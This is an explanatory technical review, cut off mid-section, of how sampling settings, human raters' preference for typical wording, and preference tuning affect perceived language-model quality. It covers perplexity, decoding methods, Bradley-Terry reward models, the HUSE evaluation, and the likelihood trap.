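# Rater preference for typical outputs and the effect of sampling on perceived model quality

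## Background: text probability, sampling and human ratings

People who rate AI-written text often score predictable, familiar wording above unusual wording. How predictable a text is depends on both the language model and sampling, the procedure that picks words using the model's probabilities. A rating can therefore reflect how typical a text is as well as how good it is, and models trained on such ratings can become biased toward typical wording.

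*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows a chat model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and gave the same joke each time (the coffee files a police report because it got mugged). Sampling settings can make this repetition more or less likely. At a low temperature, a setting that favors likely words, repeated runs tend to produce one joke or near copies of it. At a high temperature, they produce different jokes, some of which may make no sense.

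A rater who sees one answer at a time can judge whether the joke works and whether it is about coffee, and will notice the nonsense that a high temperature can produce. But the rater cannot notice repetition across runs, because the other four answers are not on the screen. The mugging joke is fine once, so a low-temperature setting that keeps repeating it could win every rating and still be a poor source of jokes.

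Raters can judge quality from a single text, but diversity is a property of a set of texts. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) defines a model's quality as the average human rating of single texts drawn from it, and its diversity as the entropy of its distribution, which measures how widely the probability is spread over possible texts. The paper gives the example of "I don't know", which is a reasonable reply in conversation but a very poor one if a chatbot gives it on every turn. *Evaluation of Text Generation*, a survey by Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), names diversity as a property that human evaluation is poorly suited to measure, however many raters take part.

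### The probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt. The product soon becomes too small to handle comfortably, so researchers take logarithms, which turn it into a sum. The result is the summed log-likelihood. It can only fall, or at best stay level, as a text gets longer, so a long text usually scores below a short one however ordinary its wording. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the per-token log-likelihood, which allows comparison across lengths. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale:

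$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}, c)\right)$$

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, with lower values for more predictable text. A perplexity of 12 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as if each token had been drawn from 12 equally likely ones.

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues give two continuations of a sentence about the Atlanta Falcons' quarterback. One is readable and has a summed log-likelihood of −74. The other soon starts repeating the prompt and has a summed log-likelihood of −14. The study fixed the length at 30 tokens, so these are about −2.5 and −0.5 per token, or perplexities of roughly 12 and 1.6. The repetitive text is far more probable, an example of the "likelihood trap", in which rated quality rises with likelihood up to a point and then falls.

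Researchers commonly measure a text's typicality by its per-token log-likelihood under a base model, which is a model trained only to predict text and not yet tuned to follow instructions or please raters.

### From probabilities to words

Suppose the joke so far reads "Because it got" and only three tokens can follow: "mugged", "roasted" and "married". The model gives them raw scores of 3, 2 and 0, the same numbers as in an example from *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026). Raising $e$ to each score and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities of 70.5, 25.9 and 3.5 percent.

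Greedy decoding takes the top token every time, so the answer is always "mugged". Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and, after every step, keeps only a fixed number with the highest log-probability. *Leashing the Inner Demons* (2022) describes the final step as picking the candidate with the best length-normalized score. Suppose the most likely token after "mugged" has a probability of 30 percent, while an exclamation mark follows "roasted" with a probability of 90 percent. Greedy decoding picks "mugged" and ends with a two-token probability of 0.705 × 0.30, or about 0.21. Beam search with a beam of two keeps both first tokens and finds "roasted!", which has a probability of 0.259 × 0.90, or about 0.23.

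The other common methods draw at random from an adjusted distribution. Temperature sampling divides every score by a number $t$ before converting the scores to probabilities. Values of $t$ below 1 widen the gaps between scores, and values above 1 narrow them. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. These methods give the following results on the three-token example.

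| Setting | "mugged" | "roasted" | "married" | Chance that five runs all give "mugged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% | 52% |
| Temperature 1 (unadjusted) | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 17% |
| Temperature 2 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% | 5% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% | 21% |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

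Top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 keep the same tokens here, but they differ when the shape of the distribution changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives two examples. After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on "4", so top-k with k = 50 keeps 49 wrong answers while top-p at 0.9 keeps none. After "I enjoy eating", dozens of foods are plausible; k = 5 excludes most of them, while top-p at 0.9 may keep more than fifty. The usual defaults for $p$ are between 0.9 and 0.95, and practitioners often apply both cutoffs together.

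Ji and colleagues show that these methods are less of a grab bag than they look. Each one chooses a distribution $q$ over the next token so as to maximize

$$\sum_v q(v)\,s(v) - \lambda\,\Omega(q)$$

where $s(v)$ is the model's score for token $v$ and $\Omega$ is a penalty. With no penalty, all the probability lands on the top-scoring token, and that is greedy decoding. If $\Omega$ is negative entropy, which penalizes concentration, the solution is $q(v) \propto \exp(s(v)/\lambda)$: ordinary sampling at temperature $\lambda$. Temperature is thus the weight on spread as against score. Top-k and top-p add a restriction on which tokens may receive any probability at all.

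*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compared the effects of decoding methods on real text. It used GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI base model, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method, then computed the perplexity of each batch under the same model. Human-written text had a perplexity of 12.4. Greedy decoding gave 1.5, and beam search gave much the same. Top-k with k = 40 gave 6.9, temperature 0.9 gave 10.3, top-p at 0.95 gave 13.1, and sampling from the unadjusted distribution gave 22.7. Nearly 74 percent of the greedy passages ended stuck in a loop, compared with 0.28 percent of the human ones. Unadjusted sampling has a higher perplexity than human text because of what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often enough to make a passage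 incoherent.

GPT-2 is a weak model by present standards, and newer models are less prone to its repetitive loops. The ordering of the decoding methods should carry over better, because it follows from how they change the probabilities. Greedy search, beam search and low temperature are forms of mode-seeking decoding, which favors the most probable continuations and so raises typicality and lowers diversity. Diverse decoding does the reverse. An experimenter who changes the temperature to test how raters respond to variety therefore also changes how predictable each text is.

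### How ratings become scores

Raters judge texts in two main ways. On an absolute scale, a rater scores one text by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example that runs from 1 for "very poor" to 5 for "excellent". In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes adding how much better it is. A five-point comparison scale allows a tie, but an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so the rater must choose. Developers mostly discard the strength of the preference and train only on which answer the rater preferred.

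Scores for single texts can be inconsistent, according to Celikyilmaz and colleagues, and in some studies raters agree with one another more when they compare texts. But comparisons don't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out that the preferred answer in a pair may be incorrect, since it only has to beat the other one. Developers don't normally use either format to show raters five answers from one system to the same prompt side by side.

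The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score $r$ and sets the probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to choose either. If answer A leads by one point, the rater chooses it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by two points, 88 percent. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. To score new text, developers train a reward model, usually a language model with an extra output that returns a single number. For each pair in the data, training minimizes $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. This adjustment is strongest when the reward model scores the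 rejected answer higher.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score reflects only whatever the annotators were responding to, on the kind of text they saw. Suppose raters pick the more predictable of two equally good jokes 55 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry gap between the jokes is then ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, and the data contain nothing to distinguish this gap from a difference in quality.

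### Preference tuning

Preference tuning uses these scores to train the language model. Lambert describes the recipe that became standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first train a base model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. They then collect pairwise choices and fit a reward model to them. InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that established the recipe, used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning on a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT). The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable.

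Left to itself, this last step would chase the reward model's mistakes as eagerly as its insights. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the tuned model $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

for prompts $x$ and answers $y$. The KL divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is large when the tuned model has become fond of answers that the starting model rarely gave. A larger $\beta$ keeps the two closer together.

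The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the temperature formula again, with the reward in place of the token score, $\beta$ in place of $t$, and the starting model's probabilities as a baseline. If every answer earns the same reward, the formula returns the starting model unchanged, so the penalty alone does not reduce variety. But a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If the starting model produces the two equally good jokes equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, their gap of 0.2 points makes the more predictable joke $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, turning an even split into 88 to 12. Actual training doesn't reach the exact solution, but the arithmetic shows how a bias too slight to notice in a few dozen comparisons can come to dominate what a model produces.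 Zhang, Yu and colleagues report such a bias in real preference data, which they call typicality bias, and argue that it contributes to mode collapse, in which a tuned model gives nearly the same answer each time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, has the same objective but trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Training has also grown well beyond the original three steps, and by 2026 leading models go through many rounds, including long stretches of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely a matter of style. A preference for familiar text could affect ratings of style the most, because style has no right answer.

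### Three things called "typical"

Log-likelihood measures how probable a text is under a particular model, given a particular prompt. For example, "Because it got mugged" is improbable in an essay on bean prices but almost certain after the first half of the joke.

Text can also be of a kind that people often write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a base model's log-likelihood as a stand-in for this, because a good base model has learned from a vast amount of human text. The approximation fails for the most probable text. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable single sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, but that will almost certainly never happen, and a typical sequence has about sixty heads. Similarly, Holtzman and colleagues found that human text seldom stays highly probable for several tokens in a row, and they suggest this is because people avoid stating the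 obvious. Loops, however, grow more probable under a model each time a phrase repeats, so a text can be extremely likely under the model and unlike anything a person would write.

Finally, text can be familiar to a particular reader. A lawyer easily reads legal phrases that most people find difficult, and a daily user of chatbots has seen phrases that were rare in print a few years ago. Word counts from a corpus are a poor guide to this kind of familiarity. The psychologist Robert Zajonc ran into the problem in the 1960s when he compared students' liking for vegetables with how often the vegetables' names appeared in print. He didn't know how often Midwestern teenagers encountered each vegetable, so he resorted to farm production figures.

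The psychological evidence below concerns how familiar a text is to a reader, whereas studies of preference data measure how probable it is under a model. Treating the two as equivalent is an assumption, which is reasonable for a broad pool of raters reading everyday prose but weaker for specialists.

### Why readers might favor the typical

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, told 72 people that they were helping with a study of how to pronounce foreign words. They saw twelve invented "Turkish" adjectives, each shown 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 25 times, then guessed on a seven-point scale whether each word meant something good or bad. The more often they had seen a word, the better they thought its meaning was, with ratings rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of showings. Each word appeared at every frequency across different participants, so the pleasantness of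 particular words cannot explain the result. This increase in liking from repeated contact alone is called the mere-exposure effect.

A rater who reads a new answer has not seen that exact text before, so the mere exposure effect matters here only if it extends to new things that resemble familiar ones. *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect* (Gordon and Holyoak, 1983) reports a test of this. Participants looked at letter strings that followed a hidden set of rules, then rated how much they liked new strings, half of which followed the rules. The 36 people who had looked at the strings without trying to memorize them rated the new rule-following strings 4.29 out of 7 on average and the others 3.89, a modest difference. People with no prior exposure showed no reliable difference (3.54 against 3.67). Of the experiments in this tradition, this one is closest to the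 case of AI text, because participants preferred new items that fit a pattern they had learned without knowing it.

One explanation is processing fluency, the idea that people find familiar things easier to take in and mistake that ease for merit. Ease can also increase liking without repetition. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports a University of Vienna experiment in which 24 participants saw portraits for half a second each. They preferred the portraits that were easy to process to the more demanding ones in both rounds of ratings, and seeing the portraits again made no difference to their liking. Zajonc had found an early hint of the same effect. Invented words that a separate group of students found easier to pronounce also tended to get better ratings, with a correlation of 0.46.

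None of these participants read paragraphs. *Middle ratings rise regardless of grammatical construction* provides the closest evidence on sentences. In that study, repeated exposure raised ratings of how well-formed sentences sounded by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Ratings rose early, then levelled off well below the top of the scale.

### Why they might not

Across the experimental literature as a whole, liking rises with the first exposures, levels off and then declines, forming an upside-down U. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* summarizes a two-factor account that attributes the rise to habituation, as a viewer learns that the new thing poses no threat, and the decline to boredom. Simple things become boring sooner than complex ones. Spacing also matters, since in the experiments of *When twice is better than once*, liking rose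 for items repeated after an interval but not for items shown twice in a row.

If this carries over to text, an annotator who reads the mugging joke once is on the rising part of the curve, where fitting a familiar pattern helps, while someone who asks for a coffee joke every morning soon reaches the falling part. Preference data mostly reflect single encounters like the annotator's.

People can also be attracted to both typicality and novelty. Among consumer products, they prefer more typical designs when novelty is equal, and more novel designs when typicality is equal. But typical products are rarely novel, so the two effects mask each other, and a simple correlation of liking with either one can be near zero. The same could happen with text. Raters may care about predictability even if a study finds no overall link between log-likelihood and ratings, because the less predictable texts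 may also have been more novel.

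## The 2019 test in which raters missed a loss of variety

Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, measured how much loss of variety human raters miss. Their score, HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation), combines people's ratings of single sentences with the probabilities the model assigns to those sentences.

The study began as a criticism of how researchers commonly evaluated text generation. Of 26 text-generation papers at a leading 2018 conference, six relied on human evaluation alone, and fourteen added a diversity measure such as perplexity on human text. Researchers who reported both nearly always collected the ratings on beam-search output but computed the perplexity from the model's unadjusted distribution. Their systems therefore appeared to produce text that was both good and varied, although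 no single way of running them did so.

### The ideal test

Suppose a fair coin decides whether a guesser sees a sentence by a person or one by the model, and the guesser has to name the source. The ideal score is twice the error rate of the best possible guesser. If the model and people never produce the same sentence, the best guesser is always right and the score is 0. If they produce the same sentences equally often, nobody can beat chance, so the error rate is one half and the score is 1.

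The best guesser needs only two numbers for a sentence: its probability under the human distribution, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and its probability under the model, $p_{\text{model}}$. Because the coin is fair, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person wrote the sentence as

$$\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}} + p_{\text{model}}}$$

and the best strategy is to answer "human" whenever $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the larger. Grammar or wit can help only by changing how often people or the model would write the sentence. Gibberish gives the model away because people hardly ever write it. A lack of variety gives it away too, because people write many sentences that the model hardly ever produces.

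Raters have a fair idea of what people write, but they don't know the model's probabilities. Suppose people use 100 headlines equally often. One model also uses all 100 equally often, and another always gives the same one. A person might have written any headline from either model, so a rater who sees them singly does best to answer "human" each time, and is wrong half the time with both models. A rater who knew the second model's probabilities would answer "model" for its one headline and "human" for the other 99, and would be wrong only when a person happened to write the repeated headline, in 0.5 percent of trials. The second model's ideal score is therefore 0.01, but the errors of the rater who doesn't know the probabilities would give it a perfect 1.

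More careful raters would not solve this. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, give a short general proof. If $s(y)$ is any score for a single text, a model's average score is

$$\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\,s(y) \le \max_y s(y)$$

and a model reaches the maximum by always producing one top-scoring text. A varied model can at best tie with it, and falls behind as soon as any of its outputs is slightly worse. The same holds for win rates against fixed opponents, and it makes no difference whether the judge is a person or a model.

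### Ratings plus probabilities

The study used ratings to estimate how often people would write a given headline, since that frequency can't be looked up. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, rated how "typical" each sentence was, and the average of 20 ratings stood in for the logarithm of $p_{\text{ref}}$. Typicality here is a human judgment, not a log-likelihood under a base model. As a check, the researchers compared such ratings with the log frequency of sentences on Reddit and found a correlation of 0.92.

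Each task used 100 human sentences and 100 model sentences. Every sentence became a point with two coordinates, its average rating and its per-token log-likelihood under the model. A nearest-neighbor classifier then guessed the source of each point from the 16 points closest to it. Twice the classifier's error rate is HUSE. Running the classifier on the ratings alone gives HUSE-Q, the quality score, and the diversity score follows from the other two:

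$$\text{HUSE-D} = 1 + \text{HUSE} - \text{HUSE-Q}$$

The reasoning is that people notice bad text, so if the model's probabilities improve the classifier's accuracy further, the cause must be missing variety. If they don't improve it, HUSE equals HUSE-Q and the diversity score is 1.

The ratings cost a dollar for every 25 sentences, and the researchers judged that up to 20 percent of the ratings were of low quality. In principle, imperfect ratings can only make model and human text look more alike, so a low HUSE is good evidence that they differ, but a high one doesn't prove that they match.

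### What happened at a lower temperature

The models wrote headlines for news articles, replies to Reddit comments, endings for short stories, and single news sentences. For stories, the study also tested a retrieval system that looked up the most relevant ending in the training data.

| Task and setting | HUSE | HUSE-Q (ratings only) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines, temperature 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
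| Headlines, temperature 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Dialogue, temperature 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Dialogue, temperature 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Story endings, temperature 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Story endings, retrieval | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| News sentences, temperature 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

Judged by ratings alone, lowering the temperature to 0.7 was a great success. The headline model's quality score rose from 0.58 to 0.92, which means that the classifier was wrong 46 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. When it could also use the model's probabilities, its error rate fell to 13 percent. The diversity score was 1 + 0.26 − 0.92 = 0.34, down from 0.95 at temperature 1.0. Dialogue followed the same pattern, with quality up from 0.56 to 0.92 and diversity down from 1.00 to 0.57. (The formula gives 0.98 for news sentences, so the published 1.02 looks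 like a slip.)

One headline from the study shows how the model's probabilities helped identify human writing when ratings could not. When the Buffalo Bills football team dismissed its president and general manager, a human editor wrote "NFL's Bills shake up front office". The model wrote a clumsier headline about the team sacking someone "as president GM and general manager". Crowdworkers gave both an average rating of 4.3. But at temperature 0.7 the model was very unlikely to write "front office", an unusual way to refer to the two jobs, and this low probability marked the headline as human.

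With 200 sentences per setting, the sampling error on HUSE and HUSE-Q is roughly 0.07. The increases in the quality score are far larger, but the drop in overall HUSE for dialogue, from 0.56 to 0.49, could be chance. So only the headline results are solid evidence that a lower temperature made the text easier to tell from human writing overall.

Hashimoto and colleagues also found that sampling at temperature 1.0 always produced diverse outputs, and concluded that human evaluation is adequate for systems that sample directly from the model. That conclusion was reasonable for their models, which had learned only to imitate text, but it is unsafe to rely on for preference-tuned models, whose outputs can be repetitive even at temperature 1.0.

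### A quality score made of typicality ratings

The study's weak point is that it measured quality by asking about typicality. Workers rating headlines were asked "How typical is the exact title" and told to consider grammar, topic and factual accuracy as well. The six answers ran from "Very Typical", for something the worker expected to see all the time, down to "Rare" and then "Invalid", for headlines with clear errors. (The paper describes the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 0 to 5 in another, and lists one average of 5.3.) An accurate headline with a surprising phrase could therefore be rated one step above a headline with factual errors.

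This is the right kind of question for the ideal test, which depends on how often people would write a sentence. But calling the result "quality" is misleading. A lower temperature makes a model choose likelier words, so its text should seem more typical whether or not it is any better. The rise to 0.92 therefore cannot show by itself that people thought the headlines had improved.

Still, HUSE-Q measures how hard it is to tell the model's ratings from those of human text, not how high the ratings are on average. It would fall again if the model's headlines became more typical than human ones. Some of the improvement probably also came from fewer plain errors. In one headline generated at temperature 1.0, vaccines "were effective against go-it-alone study says". Crowdworkers gave it 2.6, compared with 4.3 for the human headline.

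*Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020) provides better evidence on this point. It applied HUSE to headline writing again, with similar results. Full sampling scored 0.58 for quality and 0.98 for diversity, while beam search scored 0.86 and 0.18. Crowdworkers also rated how much of the information in each headline appeared in the article. Beam search was in fact more accurate as well as less varied, averaging 3.51 compared with 2.96 for full sampling and 3.63 for human headlines.

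The same paper shows why typicality and quality are hard to separate on this task. About 35 percent of the human headlines contained facts that were not in the article. Those headlines were harder to predict, with an average summed log-likelihood of −34.3, compared with −20.5 for headlines that followed directly from the article. A method that favors predictable headlines will therefore tend to avoid unsupported facts too.

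The diversity score has a related problem, since anything detectable from the probabilities but not from the ratings counts as missing variety. If raters overlook a subtle factual error in a fluent headline, the classifier may still identify the headline as machine-written from its high probability under the model, and the error then lowers the diversity score. The ratings must also track $p_{\text{ref}}$ well. The correlation of 0.92 supports this for Reddit comments, which are short and familiar to crowdworkers, but the study reports no such check for headlines or stories.

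The study is therefore good evidence that people can recognize typical text when asked to, but not that they prefer it when asked about quality. Its point about missing variety still holds, because Franca and Tong's proof applies to any score for single texts, whatever question the raters are asked.

### Later versions of the test

In his next study, Hugh Zhang, one of the HUSE researchers, worked with colleagues to compare sampling methods at equal entropy. They asked raters to score quality rather than typicality, on a scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

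*MAUVE* (2021) used no raters. It converts samples of human and model text into numerical representations, groups similar ones, and compares how the two sets spread over the groups. For GPT-2 on web text, it scored greedy decoding 0.02 out of 1, unadjusted sampling 0.88 and top-p sampling 0.94. HUSE had ranked the last two in the opposite order on headlines, with 0.55 for unadjusted sampling and 0.32 for top-p. The models and tasks differed, so these results don't settle whether cutting off unlikely words brings text closer to human writing.

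The MAUVE paper also raises a technical objection to HUSE. Top-k and top-p sampling give some texts a probability of exactly zero, so a human sentence with one excluded word has a log-likelihood of minus infinity. HUSE has no obvious way to plot such sentences, although they are the clearest sign of lost variety.

Researchers can also show raters several outputs at once, which Hashimoto and colleagues had dismissed as expensive and unnecessary. Tevet and Berant tried it in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), paying $360 for ten ratings on each of 200 sets. They had workers rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. People seem to find this difficult. According to *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), Tevet and Berant's work showed that human diversity judgments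 often mix up quality and variety. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) may have had the same problem. Raters who saw five stories at a time gave one method a lower relative diversity score than an automatic measure had, possibly because the method's stories were poor.

A model judge can also measure variety. In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026), the judge scores the quality of eight outputs and sorts the usable ones into kinds. The diversity score is 10 if all eight are usable and of different kinds, and 0 if all eight are usable but of the same kind. Four usable outputs of different kinds and four unusable ones score 3.33.

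### Models that hide their probabilities

HUSE needs the model's probability for sentences that people wrote, and many commercial systems don't supply it. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned log-probabilities and that Google's Gemini stopped returning them with version 3.0 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens at a time. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested 710 model endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, and got log-probabilities from 164 (23 percent).

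Even token probabilities may not be enough. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) notes that some services report probabilities only for text the model has just generated, not for a sentence the researcher supplies. A list of the top five tokens would also tend to omit unexpected wording like "front office".

*Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) suggests estimating hidden probabilities by sampling repeatedly. This can work for one-word answers but not for whole headlines. A headline with a summed log-likelihood of −20.5, the average for the more predictable headlines above, would turn up about once in 800 million samples.

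The probability of an answer is hard to compute for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, even when their weights are public. It is a sum over every chain of thought that could have led to the answer, as *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) explains, and there are far too many to add up. HUSE in its original form is therefore practical mainly for open-weight models that answer directly. For other models, evaluators have to look for lost variety by comparing several outputs for the same prompt.

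## Crowdworker ratings across the range of text likelihood

By 2019, researchers knew that the most probable text from a language model is often bad. They had not yet measured how people's ratings change across the whole range from improbable to highly probable text.

Much of the early evidence came from machine translation, where developers used beam search because they assumed more probable translations were better. A wider beam tends to find more probable translations, but for one English–German system in the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), quality peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell as the translations became too short. Quality here means BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one.

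In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) wrote a program that always found the most probable translation of a sentence. Adding words never raises the summed log-likelihood, so the program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. On 2,169 English sentences, beam search with a beam of 10 missed the most probable German translation 58 percent of the time but scored 30.3 BLEU. The program's translations scored 2.1 BLEU, and 52 percent of them were empty.

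Much of this is due to length. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted the exact search to translations as long as the human ones, it scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, slightly above beam search's 37.0. In open-ended writing, however, the most probable text can be bad at any length because it tends to repeat itself. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With a beam of 32, it produced a sentence that listed the same Mexican university over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, the text stopped after the prompt, much like the empty translations.

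### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues studied the range in between. They gave the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 the first 20 words of a web text and had it write exactly 30 more tokens, so short texts had no advantage. They then picked 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods, and crowdworkers rated their quality on a five-point scale.

Average ratings rose with summed log-likelihood up to −58.09 and then fell, a pattern called the likelihood trap. Averaged over 30 tokens, the peak is about −1.9 nats (natural-log units) per token, or a perplexity of about 7. The paper gives the following continuations for a prompt that complains about a company's phone menu and ends "you can still get a live".

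| Continuation begins | Summed log-likelihood | Per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "answer from a female administratoria", then garbled names | −229 | −7.6 | about 2,070 |
| "message or call on line, so I suppose they are just using that" | −86 | −2.9 | 18 |
| (peak of the ratings) | −58 | −1.9 | 7 |
| "link to a phone number here. They have changed the phone menu" | −23 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

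The least likely text is barely recognizable as language, and the most likely text begins to repeat the prompt. The two Atlanta Falcons continuations described earlier, at −74 and −14, also fall on either side of the peak.

Raters therefore don't reward predictability without limit. The rising part of the curve isn't evidence of a typicality bias either, because that bias is a preference among equally good texts, and these differed in quality. The text becomes more coherent as it moves away from garbled names, so a rater who cared only about coherence would produce the same slope.

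The location of the peak is also less certain than two decimal places suggest. The curve has only 20 points, each an average of five continuations from a mix of prompts. GPT-2 also wrote every rated text. Holtzman and colleagues found a perplexity of 12.4 for human text, making it less predictable than the continuations that raters liked best. One plausible reason is that GPT-2's unlikely words are often mistakes, while people usually choose theirs for a reason. If so, the peak shows how predictable GPT-2's best writing is, which may differ from how predictable good writing is in general.

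### Comparing samplers at equal entropy

The paper's main experiment compared samplers. Changing a sampler usually changes the variety of its output too, so a higher rating may only mean that one sampler was set more cautiously than another. Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the choice of sampler as a balance between average rated quality $Q$ and entropy $H$, and aimed for the highest value of

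$$Q(p) + \lambda H(p)$$

where $p$ is the sampler's distribution over texts and $\lambda$ is the importance of diversity for the task. Translation needs a $\lambda$ near zero, while open-ended conversation needs a larger one. To compare samplers fairly at any $\lambda$, the researchers estimated the entropy at each setting and compared ratings at equal entropy.

The researchers tested 20 settings: five each for temperature, top-k, top-p and a new method called selective sampling. They generated ten continuations per setting for each of 48 prompts, or nearly 10,000 samples in total. To qualify, crowdworkers had to rate five test continuations correctly or nearly correctly. Of 550 people, 136 passed according to the appendix, but the main text gives 146. Each qualified worker then rated five continuations of one prompt, each from a different setting.

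The researchers turned these ratings into pairs, giving +1 to the better text and −1 to the worse one, or 0 to both for a tie. The total of over 38,000 paired ratings overstates the amount of data because it counts every pair twice, once in each direction. The 1,930 sets of five contain about 19,000 distinct comparisons, based on fewer than 10,000 individual ratings.

Raters often disagreed. When five workers each rated the same 150 sets, their agreement on pairs was 0.196, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average ratings were more stable. Two separate groups of workers, one recruited at midnight and the other at noon, both preferred top-p to top-k and temperature sampling and strongly disliked text from the unadjusted distribution.

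In the full experiment, unadjusted sampling had the highest entropy and the lowest ratings, and ratings generally rose as diversity fell. At high entropy, temperature, top-k and top-p all scored about the same. At low entropy, top-p scored highest, followed by top-k and then temperature. Differences in diversity can therefore explain much of one sampler's apparent superiority over another, but not top-p's lead at low entropy, because the samplers in that comparison were equally diverse.

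### Pairs with the same likelihood

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether likelihood alone could explain the ratings. They paired continuations from three common sampler settings with unadjusted samples that had the same summed log-likelihood, and asked crowdworkers which text in each pair was better. Raters clearly preferred text sampled at temperature 0.7, whereas the votes would have split evenly if only total likelihood mattered. The results for the other two settings were less clear.

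Texts with the same total log-likelihood can be very different. For example, two 30-token continuations could both have a log-likelihood of −60. In one, every token contributes −2. In the other, 29 tokens contribute −1.7 each and the last contributes −10.7, which means the model gave it a chance of about 1 in 44,000. That token may well be nonsense, and the predictable words around it offset it in the total but don't make up for it to a reader. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 makes such tokens much rarer. This fits the researchers' suggestion that token-by-token samplers favor texts in which each token is likely in its context, which is a stricter condition than a high total.

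The result also affects how to interpret studies that measure typicality by average per-token log-likelihood, because two texts can have the same average even when one is ordinary throughout and the other is mostly cliché with one bizarre word.

### The failure of selective sampling

Selective sampling was a more direct attempt to use likelihood as a stand-in for quality. It makes the probability of a whole text proportional to $p(x)^{1/t}$, with a global temperature $t$ below 1, whereas ordinary temperature adjusts probabilities one token at a time.

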